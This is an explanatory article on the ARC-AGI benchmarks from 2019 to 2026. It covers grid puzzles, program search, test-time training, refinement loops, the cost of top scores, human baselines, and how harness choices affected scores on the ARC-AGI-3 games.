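score ≈ 34 + 3 × log₂(*k* / 2,048)

By this formula, reaching 50% would take about 100,000 programs per puzzle. Greenblatt reached it with about 8,000, because the corrections raised the score from 37% to 50%. He tested the method on 100 of the public evaluation puzzles, so the standard error is five points. On the semi-private set, a version with fewer programs scored 43%.

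Greenblatt attributed many of his system's failures to GPT-4o, which often misread the colours of cells in larger grids and made off-by-one errors in its code. LeGris and colleagues compared their participants with Greenblatt's system on all 400 evaluation puzzles, with two attempts per puzzle. The system missed 225 puzzles that at least one participant solved, and it solved only two that every participant missed.

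### Training on one puzzle at a time

Greenblatt left GPT-4o's weights unchanged. Several teams in the 2024 contest instead adjusted their models' weights for each puzzle, as did Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*.

A puzzle has far too few examples for ordinary training, so the system makes more. On the invented puzzle, it can hide the output of Example 2 and train the model to predict it from Example 1, then do the reverse. It can also rotate or mirror all the grids, which gives eight versions of each example, and swap the colours, so that green turns into yellow instead of red into blue. With ten colour schemes, two examples become 160 practice questions. In some of them the mirror runs from top to bottom, but the idea is the same.

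After training on these, the model predicts the test grid in several of the altered versions. The system undoes the alteration in each prediction and takes a vote among the results. If the model has learned to mirror and recolour, most versions should give the same answer, while random mistakes should differ between versions. The system then starts afresh for the next puzzle.

A model can also predict the coloured cells directly, without writing down the rule as program search does. The two methods tend to solve different puzzles, so teams improved their scores by combining them. A joint entry by researchers from MIT and Cornell scored 47.5% on the semi-private set.

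ARC Prize 2024 offered more than $1 million in prizes, including $600,000 for a score of 85% in the Kaggle contest. The contest drew 1,430 teams, which had to run their systems offline on modest hardware. MindsAI got the highest score on the private set, 55.5%, but declined to publish its code, so it could not win a prize. First prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Both teams used test-time training. According to Vahdati and colleagues, MindsAI's model had scored about 5% without it.

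The contest raised the best private score by 22 points in about five months, after a rise of only 13 points in the previous four years. No team reached 85%. Scores were often higher on the public puzzles than on the hidden ones. The ARChitects' method scored about 72% on the public evaluation puzzles, about 18 points above its contest score. The public puzzles may be easier, and teams had also been developing their systems on them for years.

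### o3 and sampled reasoning

On 20 December 2024, six weeks after the contest closed, OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports tests of o3 with 6 and 1,024 samples per puzzle.

A sample is a separate attempt at the whole puzzle. On the invented one, an attempt might start with the rule that red cells turn blue and move right, then replace the move with a mirror because one cell in Example 2 stays in the centre. Some attempts would go wrong, and comparing many makes it easier to discard the bad answers. OpenAI did not publish how o3 chose among its samples. Chollet suspected that a second model guided the search by picking out promising lines of reasoning. Reasoning in words is more flexible than Python, but a computer can't run it on the examples to check it.

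| System, late 2024 | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt | 14% | 21% |
| o1-preview, one attempt | 18% | 21% |
| Greenblatt: sampled programs | 43% | 42% |
| MIT and Cornell: programs and test-time training | 47.5% | 62.8% |
| Jeremy Berman: programs improved over many rounds | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| o3, 6 samples | 75.7% | 82.8% |
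| o3, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 91.5% |

Even with six samples, o3 beat the best earlier semi-private score by 22 points. It wrote about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings, so the higher setting's gain came almost entirely from more samples rather than longer reasoning. Using 171 times as many samples added 12 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling. That is about half of what Greenblatt gained per doubling, though gains usually shrink as fewer unsolved puzzles remain.

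ARC Prize puts the cost of o3 at about $27 per puzzle at the smaller setting, with six samples, and $4,560 at the larger, with 1,024. o3 had no public price at the time, so these are estimates, which ARC Prize has since recalculated using the price of o3-pro, a later OpenAI model. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original figure for the smaller setting, $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. ARC Prize's table still lists $167 per public puzzle at that setting, apparently left over from an earlier revision. At the o3-pro price, the figure would be about $22.

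### Practice on the public puzzles

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles, but gave no further details. This training is open to objection because ARC was supposed to measure how well a system handles rules it has hardly practised. By comparison, the people in LeGris and colleagues' study had solved one tutorial puzzle before they began.

ARC Prize described o3 as able to adapt to tasks it had never encountered. ARC Prize let developers train on the public puzzles, but the semi-private puzzles had different rules, so OpenAI could not have copied their answers from the training set. Contest teams could also train on the public puzzles, and none came near o3's score.

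This is a good answer to the charge of copying, but 300 practice puzzles can also teach a model the format and recurring ideas such as mirroring. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how much that helped o3. Testing o3 without the extra training would have shown this, but ARC Prize said it had not yet run that test, and the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version.

Training on ARC puzzles continued after o3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first described the model as trained only on the public training puzzles, but a correction added that the training data also included the public evaluation puzzles. Anthropic also replaced the public scores in its chart with scores on semi-private puzzles, which the model had not trained on. Scores on the public evaluation set are now weak evidence of any large model's ability, since the answers are online and at least one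 developer has trained on them.

### When the test closed

By December 2024, about five years after ARC-AGI-1's release, specialised systems had outscored the average crowd worker on it. On the public evaluation set, Berman's system scored 58.5% and the joint MIT and Cornell entry scored 62.8%, compared with 55.2% for the average crowd worker. Later in December, o3 beat that average by a wide margin.

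Until early 2026, no AI system reached the 92.5% mark set by the two people who tried the private set. o3 had scored 87.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% in December 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 93.0%, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96.0%. Opus 4.6's half-point lead over the human mark is too small to be decisive on 100 puzzles. The AI scores also come from the semi-private set, while the human scores come from the private set.

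There is no clear date when general models that had never trained on ARC-AGI-1's examples closed the test. OpenAI trained o3 on these examples, Anthropic trained at least one Claude model on them, and the colour codes in Gemini's reasoning suggest that Google did something similar.

### How the cost fell

| Date | System | Semi-private score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, 6 samples | 75.7% | About $27 |
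| December 2024 | o3, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| By early 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | $7.17 |

Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost of a top score fell by a factor of 390 in a year, from o3 with 1,024 samples to GPT-5.2 Pro. They attribute most of this to taking fewer samples rather than to more efficient reasoning. The arithmetic partly supports this, since going from 1,024 samples to 6 made o3 170 times cheaper, which leaves a factor of only 2.3 for the change from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro.

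Cutting o3 to six samples lowered its score by 12 points. GPT-5.2 Pro beat this cheaper version by 15 points for less than half the price, and Gemini 3 Flash beat it by nine points at about 1/160 of the cost. Newer models evidently needed fewer attempts to get a puzzle right.

The survey also fits a formula to the systems that reported their costs:

accuracy = α + 0.15 × log₁₀(cost)

By this formula, spending ten times as much adds 15 points, and the survey concludes that reaching 100% would be prohibitively expensive. The formula is a poor guide to any single system. It predicts a 33-point gain for o3 from a 170-fold increase in cost, almost three times the actual gain. It also doesn't account for better models, which have raised the scores achievable at any given cost. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored within four points of 100% for about $7 a puzzle.

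Whether AI is now cheaper than people depends on how much people cost per puzzle. The survey puts this at $0.30 to $0.60, assuming that a person needs one or two minutes and earns the median wage. That is too low for crowd workers, who averaged 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on the evaluation puzzles. LeGris and colleagues paid them $10 for five puzzles, or $2 each, and ARC Prize says it paid about $5 per puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore cost about as much per puzzle as a crowd worker and was right far more often.

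Systems have continued to get cheaper. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes one that costs $0.25 per puzzle and is about as accurate as an earlier system that scored 77.1% at about $2.56 per puzzle. A more elaborate version costs $0.62 and scores nearly ten points higher. The comparison is rough because the systems were not all tested on the same puzzles.

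The top scores have little room left to rise. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the semi-private set in July 2026, midway between the two human testers' scores on the private set. It got the same score at both reasoning settings tested, so extra reasoning no longer made a visible difference. Researchers who still use the puzzles have started asking other questions. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) ask whether a system that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related tasks. In the invented puzzle, that might mean mirroring a larger grid or identifying a grid where someone had applied the rule wrongly.

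### Small models trained from scratch

A few researchers have tried to solve the puzzles without a large language model, using networks that start with random weights and learn only from ARC-style puzzles. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its own answer, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. It has 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), whereas large language models can have a trillion or more. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and trains on each puzzle separately. It scored between 20% and 34%, depending on the puzzle set.

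The blog post *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It reached 44% on the public evaluation set after an hour and a half of training on one consumer graphics card. The 67 cents covers both training the model and generating its answers, while the costs listed for commercial models leave out pretraining, so the two can't be compared directly.

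The post disputes the usual explanation for the Tiny Recursive Model's success, which is repeated revision. The post's own model does about as well without it, so revision may not be what matters. The post also calls the figure of 7 million parameters misleading, because the Tiny Recursive Model has more than 100 million additional trained parameters that identify which puzzle it is working on.

Experiments with the 67-cent model suggest that its score depends heavily on how it represents the puzzles. Normally it receives each cell's position in the grid and a learned label for each puzzle. Its score fell to 24% when it received the cells as one long line, and removing the labels had the same effect.

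These models still score well below the average crowd worker's 60.2%. They also learn from many puzzles at once. The 67-cent model trains on the examples from all the evaluation puzzles, although it never sees the test answers. When its developer trained it on each puzzle separately, it scored 20%, so more than half of its score depended on what it had learned from other puzzles. This is a milder version of the advantage o3 got from the public training set.

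## ARC-AGI-2: harder grid puzzles, 2025 to 2026

ARC Prize released the second version of its grid puzzles on 24 March 2025, three months after OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first version. The format stayed the same. At launch, ARC Prize reported that language models that answer without reasoning first scored 0%, and that public reasoning models scored in the single digits. By early 2026, a Google model had reached 85%.

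### How the puzzles changed

Work on the new version began in late 2021, long before anyone had come near closing the old one. The main complaint was that brute-force program search could solve too many of the old puzzles. Chollet and colleagues therefore removed every puzzle that any team had solved in the 2020 contest from the evaluation sets. The new puzzles have larger grids, more objects and more ideas per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues describe four ways in which they made the rules harder:

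- Several rules apply at once. In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured shapes and put each into the hole that matches it.
- Each step depends on the one before. The solver places objects one at a time, and the position of each depends on where the last one went.
- The rule depends on context. Shapes stack up on the left or the right, and a cue such as the colour of their outline decides which.
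- The puzzle defines its own symbols. Rectangles with holes serve as a key, which gives the colour for any shape with the same number of holes.

Adding a border to each grid turns the small mirror puzzle from the first version into a context puzzle. For example, a grey border could mean "mirror from left to right" and a yellow border "mirror from top to bottom", while red cells turn blue in both cases. A program made only of "mirror" and "replace red with blue" would fail because it doesn't check the border to choose the mirror direction.

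Systems that had done well on the old puzzles did very badly on the new ones. These are scores on the semi-private sets in May 2025:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 contest (program search) | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Winner of the 2024 contest (test-time training) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium reasoning | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |

A score of 3% on 120 puzzles means solving fewer than four, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. Scores were also low partly because the makers had removed old puzzles that the 2020 winner could solve and designed new ones around weaknesses they had seen in reasoning models.

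### What people scored

News reports at the launch gave two different human scores, both at $17 per puzzle. *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* (Johnivan, 2025) gave an average of 60%, while The Decoder wrote that a human panel solves 100%. Both numbers come from ARC Prize's study, but only the 60% measures how well a typical person did.

In a conference room in San Diego, 407 people made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids over 515 sessions of 90 minutes, and 62% of the attempts were correct. Many of those grids did not make it into the final test. Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between people's scores and their occupation or their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles, which is good evidence that the puzzles don't require special training.

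The 100% reflects the rule that at least two people had to solve each puzzle, but solving one of its test grids was enough. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, so some very hard ones could get through by luck. If a share *p* of people can solve a puzzle and *n* people try it, then

P(at least two solve it) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

A puzzle that only one person in nine can solve has a 26% chance of being solved by at least two of nine testers, which is enough to pass the two-person rule. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* raises the possibility that some hard puzzles passed by chance in this way. It notes that more than 300 candidate puzzles failed the rule, so the makers had evidently written plenty of hard ones.

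The same post suggests that the average may also be low because some puzzles have several equally good answers. ARC Prize says it allows two attempts partly because some puzzles are ambiguous on purpose. Two attempts are enough for a puzzle with two good answers, but if every puzzle had three, even a perfect solver would average only 67%. The best systems now score far above that, so such puzzles can't be common, unless the systems have learned which answers the makers prefer.

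The study's rules probably lowered people's scores too. Participants got $115 to $150 for a session plus $5 for each correct puzzle, so they could earn more by skipping hard puzzles, including some they might have solved with more patience. A skipped puzzle still counted as an attempt if they had looked at it for more than five seconds.

It is also unclear how much harder the new puzzles are for people. *ARC-AGI-3* gives average solving times of about 30 seconds for the first version and 5 minutes for the second. But Chollet and colleagues report an average of 2.7 minutes for the second, and crowd workers who tried the first version's evaluation puzzles took more than six minutes per attempt. These times come from different people and puzzle sets, so they are weak evidence for a tenfold increase in solving time.

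### From 3% to 85%

The closure line depends on the human baseline. By the forum post's estimate, the average participant scored 53% on the semi-private puzzles, which would put the line at 48%. People solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, which would put it at 61%. The two-person rule gives a baseline of 100%, which would put it at 95%.

Scores stayed in single digits until well into 2025 and then rose quickly. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) dates the first results for Google's Gemini 3 models to 18 November. Two days later Poetiq, a small AI company, announced a system built on Gemini 3 Pro, and ARC Prize then verified its score. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) compares the cost of Poetiq's system with that of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The other 2025 figures come from ARC Prize (2025), The Decoder and the forum post, and the 2026 costs come from *Gemini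 Takes the Lead*.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | o3, low reasoning | 4% | About $200 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| By 5 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| By 5 December 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, highest reasoning | 52.9% | $1.90 |
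| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% | $3.47 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, newer version | 85% | Not given |

Poetiq's system reached the average-participant baseline in late 2025, about eight months after the test's release, and GPT-5.2 passed it in December without any extra software. AI systems had reached the 66% baseline by early 2026, but none of them had reached 95%.

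Models also became cheaper than the people in the study. The human cost of $17 must be mostly the attendance fee, since participants earned only $5 for a correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $1 and was right more often than the average participant.

### Refinement loops

ARC Prize called 2025 the year of the refinement loop. A system with such a loop proposes an answer or a program, checks it against the puzzle's examples, and uses the errors to make a better one. On the border puzzle, the loop might run like this:

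1. A language model writes a program that mirrors every grid from left to right and turns red into blue.
2. A computer runs the program on the examples. It gets the grey-bordered grids right and the yellow-bordered one wrong.
3. The model sees the wrong output next to the correct one and rewrites the program so that it checks the border first.
4. The new program reproduces all the examples, so the system runs it on the test grid.

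Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 system made one round of corrections in this way, while the newer systems make many. Jeremy Berman's system keeps its candidate rules in plain English. Eric Pang's writes Python and builds a library of useful pieces as it goes. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, also fine-tunes the language model on the record of its own searches after each round of searching for programs, so that the next round starts from a better model. It reached up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-written library of operations.

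CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, does without both a language model and written programs. It spends about 20 minutes per puzzle adjusting its tiny network on a consumer graphics card. The aim is to find the shortest complete description of the puzzle:

total length = length of the rule + length of the corrections it needs

For example, the rule "always mirror from left to right" might take 40 bits to write down, plus another 60 to correct its mistakes on the yellow-bordered example. A rule that checks the border might take 55 bits and need no corrections, so it would be preferred for its shorter total. Listing every output would also need no corrections, but would take far more bits. CompressARC uses the network in place of a written rule, and makes small adjustments to the network's weights instead of searching through programs. CompressARC scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

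The Tiny Recursive Model scored 8%. It keeps a draft answer *y* and a set of working numbers *z* for each puzzle *x*, and the same small network *f* updates both:

z ← f(x, y, z), repeated n times

y ← f(y, z)

The Tiny Recursive Model repeats this cycle up to 16 times. ARC Prize counts it as a refinement loop, though in a looser sense, because it revises its draft without any outside check, while SOAR can test a program by running it.

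Poetiq's result is the clearest evidence that loops help. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Poetiq's software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at about 38 times the cost. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 for about $60 per puzzle. But a few months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23 points more than Poetiq's system for about a thirtieth of the price. *Gemini Takes the Lead* attributes Gemini 3.1 Pro's gains mainly to a better model, because it used about as many tokens as its predecessor on a different set of tests.

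Reasoning models also check and revise their own work, so the comparison doesn't show that loops stopped mattering. ARC Prize found reasoning in which Claude Opus 4.5 flagged that a solution might break a constraint and then looked for a different solution. It also found that models often reason longer than they need to. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

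### The contests of 2025 and 2026

Entries in the yearly Kaggle contest still have to run offline, which rules out commercial models that run only on a company's servers. In 2025 each entry had 12 hours on four graphics cards to solve 240 puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle. The Decoder puts the computing budget at about $50 per entry, or about $0.21 per puzzle.

None of the 1,455 teams came near the 85% needed for the $700,000 grand prize. Two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, came first with 24.03% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. NVIDIA describes their entry, NVARC, as a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. Sorokin and Puget generated large numbers of artificial practice puzzles for it, then used test-time training, as the 2024 winners, the ARChitects, had done. The ARChitects came second this time with 16.53%. Their new model fills in a partly hidden grid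 and goes over its answer again, instead of writing the cells one after another. MindsAI came third with 12.64%, and nobody else reached 7%.

A year later the winning score was almost four times as high. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles in results released on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, who entered as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. That score has a standard error of 2.6 points on 120 puzzles, so it is well above any estimate of the average person's score and just short of the 95% line. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI grand prize. The award would have gone to the top scorer in any case under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, because this was the last official contest with these puzzles.

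All the winning solutions are open source. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts to each puzzle while solving it. This explanation covers both the grid and the games contests, so it gives little information about what set Chen's system apart.

Smaller systems also improved. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, more than four times the Tiny Recursive Model's score.

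In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far a system could get without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, looks for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It keeps many candidates, varies the promising ones, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. It solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles (13.33%) at $0.000035 per puzzle. MindsAI scored about the same on the private puzzles in 2025, but Case and Danger could look at the puzzles used to test AlexNot.

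AlexNot is also more than eight times as accurate as the program search that won in 2020, so the new design made the puzzles much harder for such searches but did not stop them from solving some. Combined with NVARC, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, against 24.03% for NVARC alone on the private set. The leaderboard and private sets are meant to be equally hard, so the 7.5-point gain suggests that the symbolic program solves some puzzles that the neural network misses.

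### Whether models had practised the format

Keeping the test puzzles private makes it hard for a model to memorise answers, but a developer can still prepare a model for them without seeing one. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which a model invents new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them, and a computer checks the answers. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the process, possibly with millions of puzzles. After enough practice, a hidden puzzle about borders and mirrors may closely resemble one the model has already solved.

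ARC Prize believes that some kind of practice, accidental or deliberate, has helped the leading models, but it can't say by how much. Its published evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without being told it. The model could have learned the code as easily from web pages about ARC as from generated practice puzzles.

The contest results are better evidence that such practice works. NVARC relied heavily on artificial puzzles and beat every other entry in 2025 with a fairly small model. The model with 76 million parameters had no general pretraining, so it presumably learned most of its skills from grid puzzles. But practice on the old puzzles was not enough by itself, since the 2024 winner had plenty of it and scored 2.5% on the new ones.

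ARC Prize had also made practice more useful by matching the public and hidden evaluation sets so closely that people's average scores on them differed by no more than one percentage point. This made scores comparable, but it also meant that training on puzzles like the public ones was preparation for the hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3* now recommends that test makers keep hidden puzzles unlike anything they publish.

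As with the first version, training on ARC puzzles makes it uncertain when general models closed the test. To measure how much that training helped, researchers would need equally hard puzzles in a format the models had not been trained on. The leading models at first scored below 1% on the games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, but these games are only a rough substitute because they also require a player to explore and work out the goal.

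## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions, 2026

On 25 March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The examples in a grid puzzle contain everything a solver needs, but a player of these games has to learn the rules by trying things out and work out how to win. The best model at release scored 0.5%. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the testing software preserved the model's reasoning between moves, and 62.7% when it didn't.

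### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

In a hypothetical game of this kind, the screen shows a red square, a blue square and two grey outlines. When the player presses the first key, the red square moves one cell to the left and the blue one moves one cell to the right. After a few more tries, the player works out that blue always mirrors red. The level ends when both squares are inside the outlines, but the player isn't told this. In the next level, a wall stops the blue square while the red one keeps moving, and the player has to use the wall to get both into place.

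According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out numbers, letters, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". To guard against brute force, they also required that random play solve each non-tutorial level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and most work differently. Practice on the public games should therefore help less than practice on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles did.

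### Scoring by the number of actions

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. Reasoning between moves doesn't count. If the human count for a level is *h* and the agent needs *a* actions, then

level score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

If five people finish a level of the mirror game in 14, 17, 20, 26 and 45 actions, the human count is the middle value, 20. An agent that needs 25 actions scores (20/25)², or 64%, and one that needs 40 scores 25%. ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the human count, here 100 actions, where finishing would score only 4%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trial and error, and the limit of 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from distorting the result.

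Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. An agent that matches the human count on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%. It can't make up for the missing level by playing the early ones very efficiently, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average over all games.

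The human count stayed essentially the same between the April paper and September. The paper uses the "upper median" number of actions among people who completed a level, which ARC Prize called the median in its September account. The two measures differ only when an even number of people finish. If the person who took 45 actions had given up, the upper median would still be 20, while the ordinary median would be 18.5.

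Both versions leave out people who didn't finish the level, so a score of 100% represents a typical successful player, not a typical person. Ten people tried each game, and at least two had to solve it, as with ARC-AGI-2. Solving a game meant completing every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used ARC Prize's game logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48%.

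### What went wrong in the first games

At launch, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private games. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better in May, with 0.43% and 0.18%. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers went through 160 replays of these two models on the public games and found three common failures:

- **Seeing an effect without finding the rule.** In one game, Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth move that a key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key dipped it in paint. It never combined the two to reproduce the target pattern.
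- **Mistaking the game for a familiar one.** The models kept treating the games as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout.
- **Winning a level for the wrong reason.** Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model stuck to its mistaken theory and never recovered.

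The two models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it. GPT-5.5 often named the right idea but didn't commit to it. In a game about reflections, it noticed the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

Coding agents did much of this analysis, and people checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official test, so the researchers studied it in a separate mode that asked it to explain itself. This makes the comparison between the two models less certain than the examples of individual mistakes.

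### OpenAI's two settings

A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the screen and passes its actions back to the game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and OpenAI argued that the harness caused much of the model's confusion. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning but kept its past moves and some short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 40 screens.

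In the mirror game, a model might work out on its fifth move that blue mirrors red. Unless it put this in a note, it would have to work it out again on the sixth. After 50 moves or so, it would also lose the moves that had revealed the rule.

OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier thinking available, and compaction summarises old material when the record gets too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

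This result also casts doubt on part of the May analysis. A model that loses its reasoning after every move is likely to keep reopening questions it has already settled, as GPT-5.5 did. But forgetting doesn't explain as well why Opus 4.7 tended to stick with a wrong theory.

On 24 July, five days before OpenAI published its account, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize had time to test it only at high reasoning effort, not the maximum. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its single setup as the fairest way to compare companies. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features already in Anthropic's. Sol's 38.3% doesn't show that it beat Opus 5, because that score is from the easier public games. In the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public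 games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

### Why ARC Prize now reports two scores

ARC Prize had reasons to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one around three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but the model still scored 0% on a different one. A harness can evidently contain its designers' solutions to particular kinds of game, whereas ARC Prize wanted to measure the model itself.

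*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a harness in which models write the rules of each game as a program, check it against the moves so far, and plan inside it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99% this way. The researchers used the stronger model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which helped somewhat. According to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, ARC Prize doesn't normally check scores on the public games. It has also released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. The 99% is good evidence that these models could play the public games with help, but weak evidence about the hidden ones.

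OpenAI's settings are different because they contain nothing specific to these games. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, it used two harnesses:

- **Standard:** every company's model gets the same minimal interface. A model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write.
- **Provider Adapter:** the model also uses the memory features its developer built. For Astra, these keep its private reasoning between moves and summarise long conversations.

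ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best scores on the semi-private games were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the adapter, it scored above 96% at every reasoning setting. Across the games it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

ARC Prize kept both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness allows companies to be compared on equal terms. It contains all the information needed to solve the games, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should manage with it. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. The adapter is better for comparing models with people, because the human testers remembered their thoughts from one move to the next and didn't have to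 rely on written notes.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played in the Standard harness. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large for two months. That comparison is slightly uneven if the prompt changed between the two tests. ARC Prize had already reworded it once, at about the time of its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, to more clearly invite models to carry notes forward.

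### When the test closed

The human baseline is 100%, so the closure line is 95%. GPT-6 Astra closed the test with the Provider Adapter on 3 September 2026, a little over five months after the test's release. With the Standard harness, the test was still open in December, when the best score was 81.2%. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of such a score on 55 games is at most about five points.

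OpenAI estimates that the average tester scores 43%, a much lower threshold, and Astra passed it in both harnesses. Claude Opus 5 may have already closed the test by this measure in July, because the 48% seems to describe the public games, and people find the hidden games harder. It did so if the average person scores 35% or less on the semi-private games.

It is harder to tell whether Astra had been trained on similar games. By May, people and AI systems had played more than a million ARC-AGI-3 games, so developers had plenty of material to train on, and they could also have generated similar games. The choice of harness doesn't prevent this. Differences between the public and hidden games offer some protection, but ARC Prize can't inspect a company's training data.

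### How Astra played

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human count on 96% of levels. On average it used 51.7% fewer actions per level, or roughly 10 on a level that takes people 20. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI.

The result is impressive, but the comparison somewhat favours the model. Human testers received $5 for each game they finished and nothing for using fewer actions, so they had little reason to think for long before trying something. Astra could reason at length before every move. However, OpenAI reports that models aren't told how the test is scored either.

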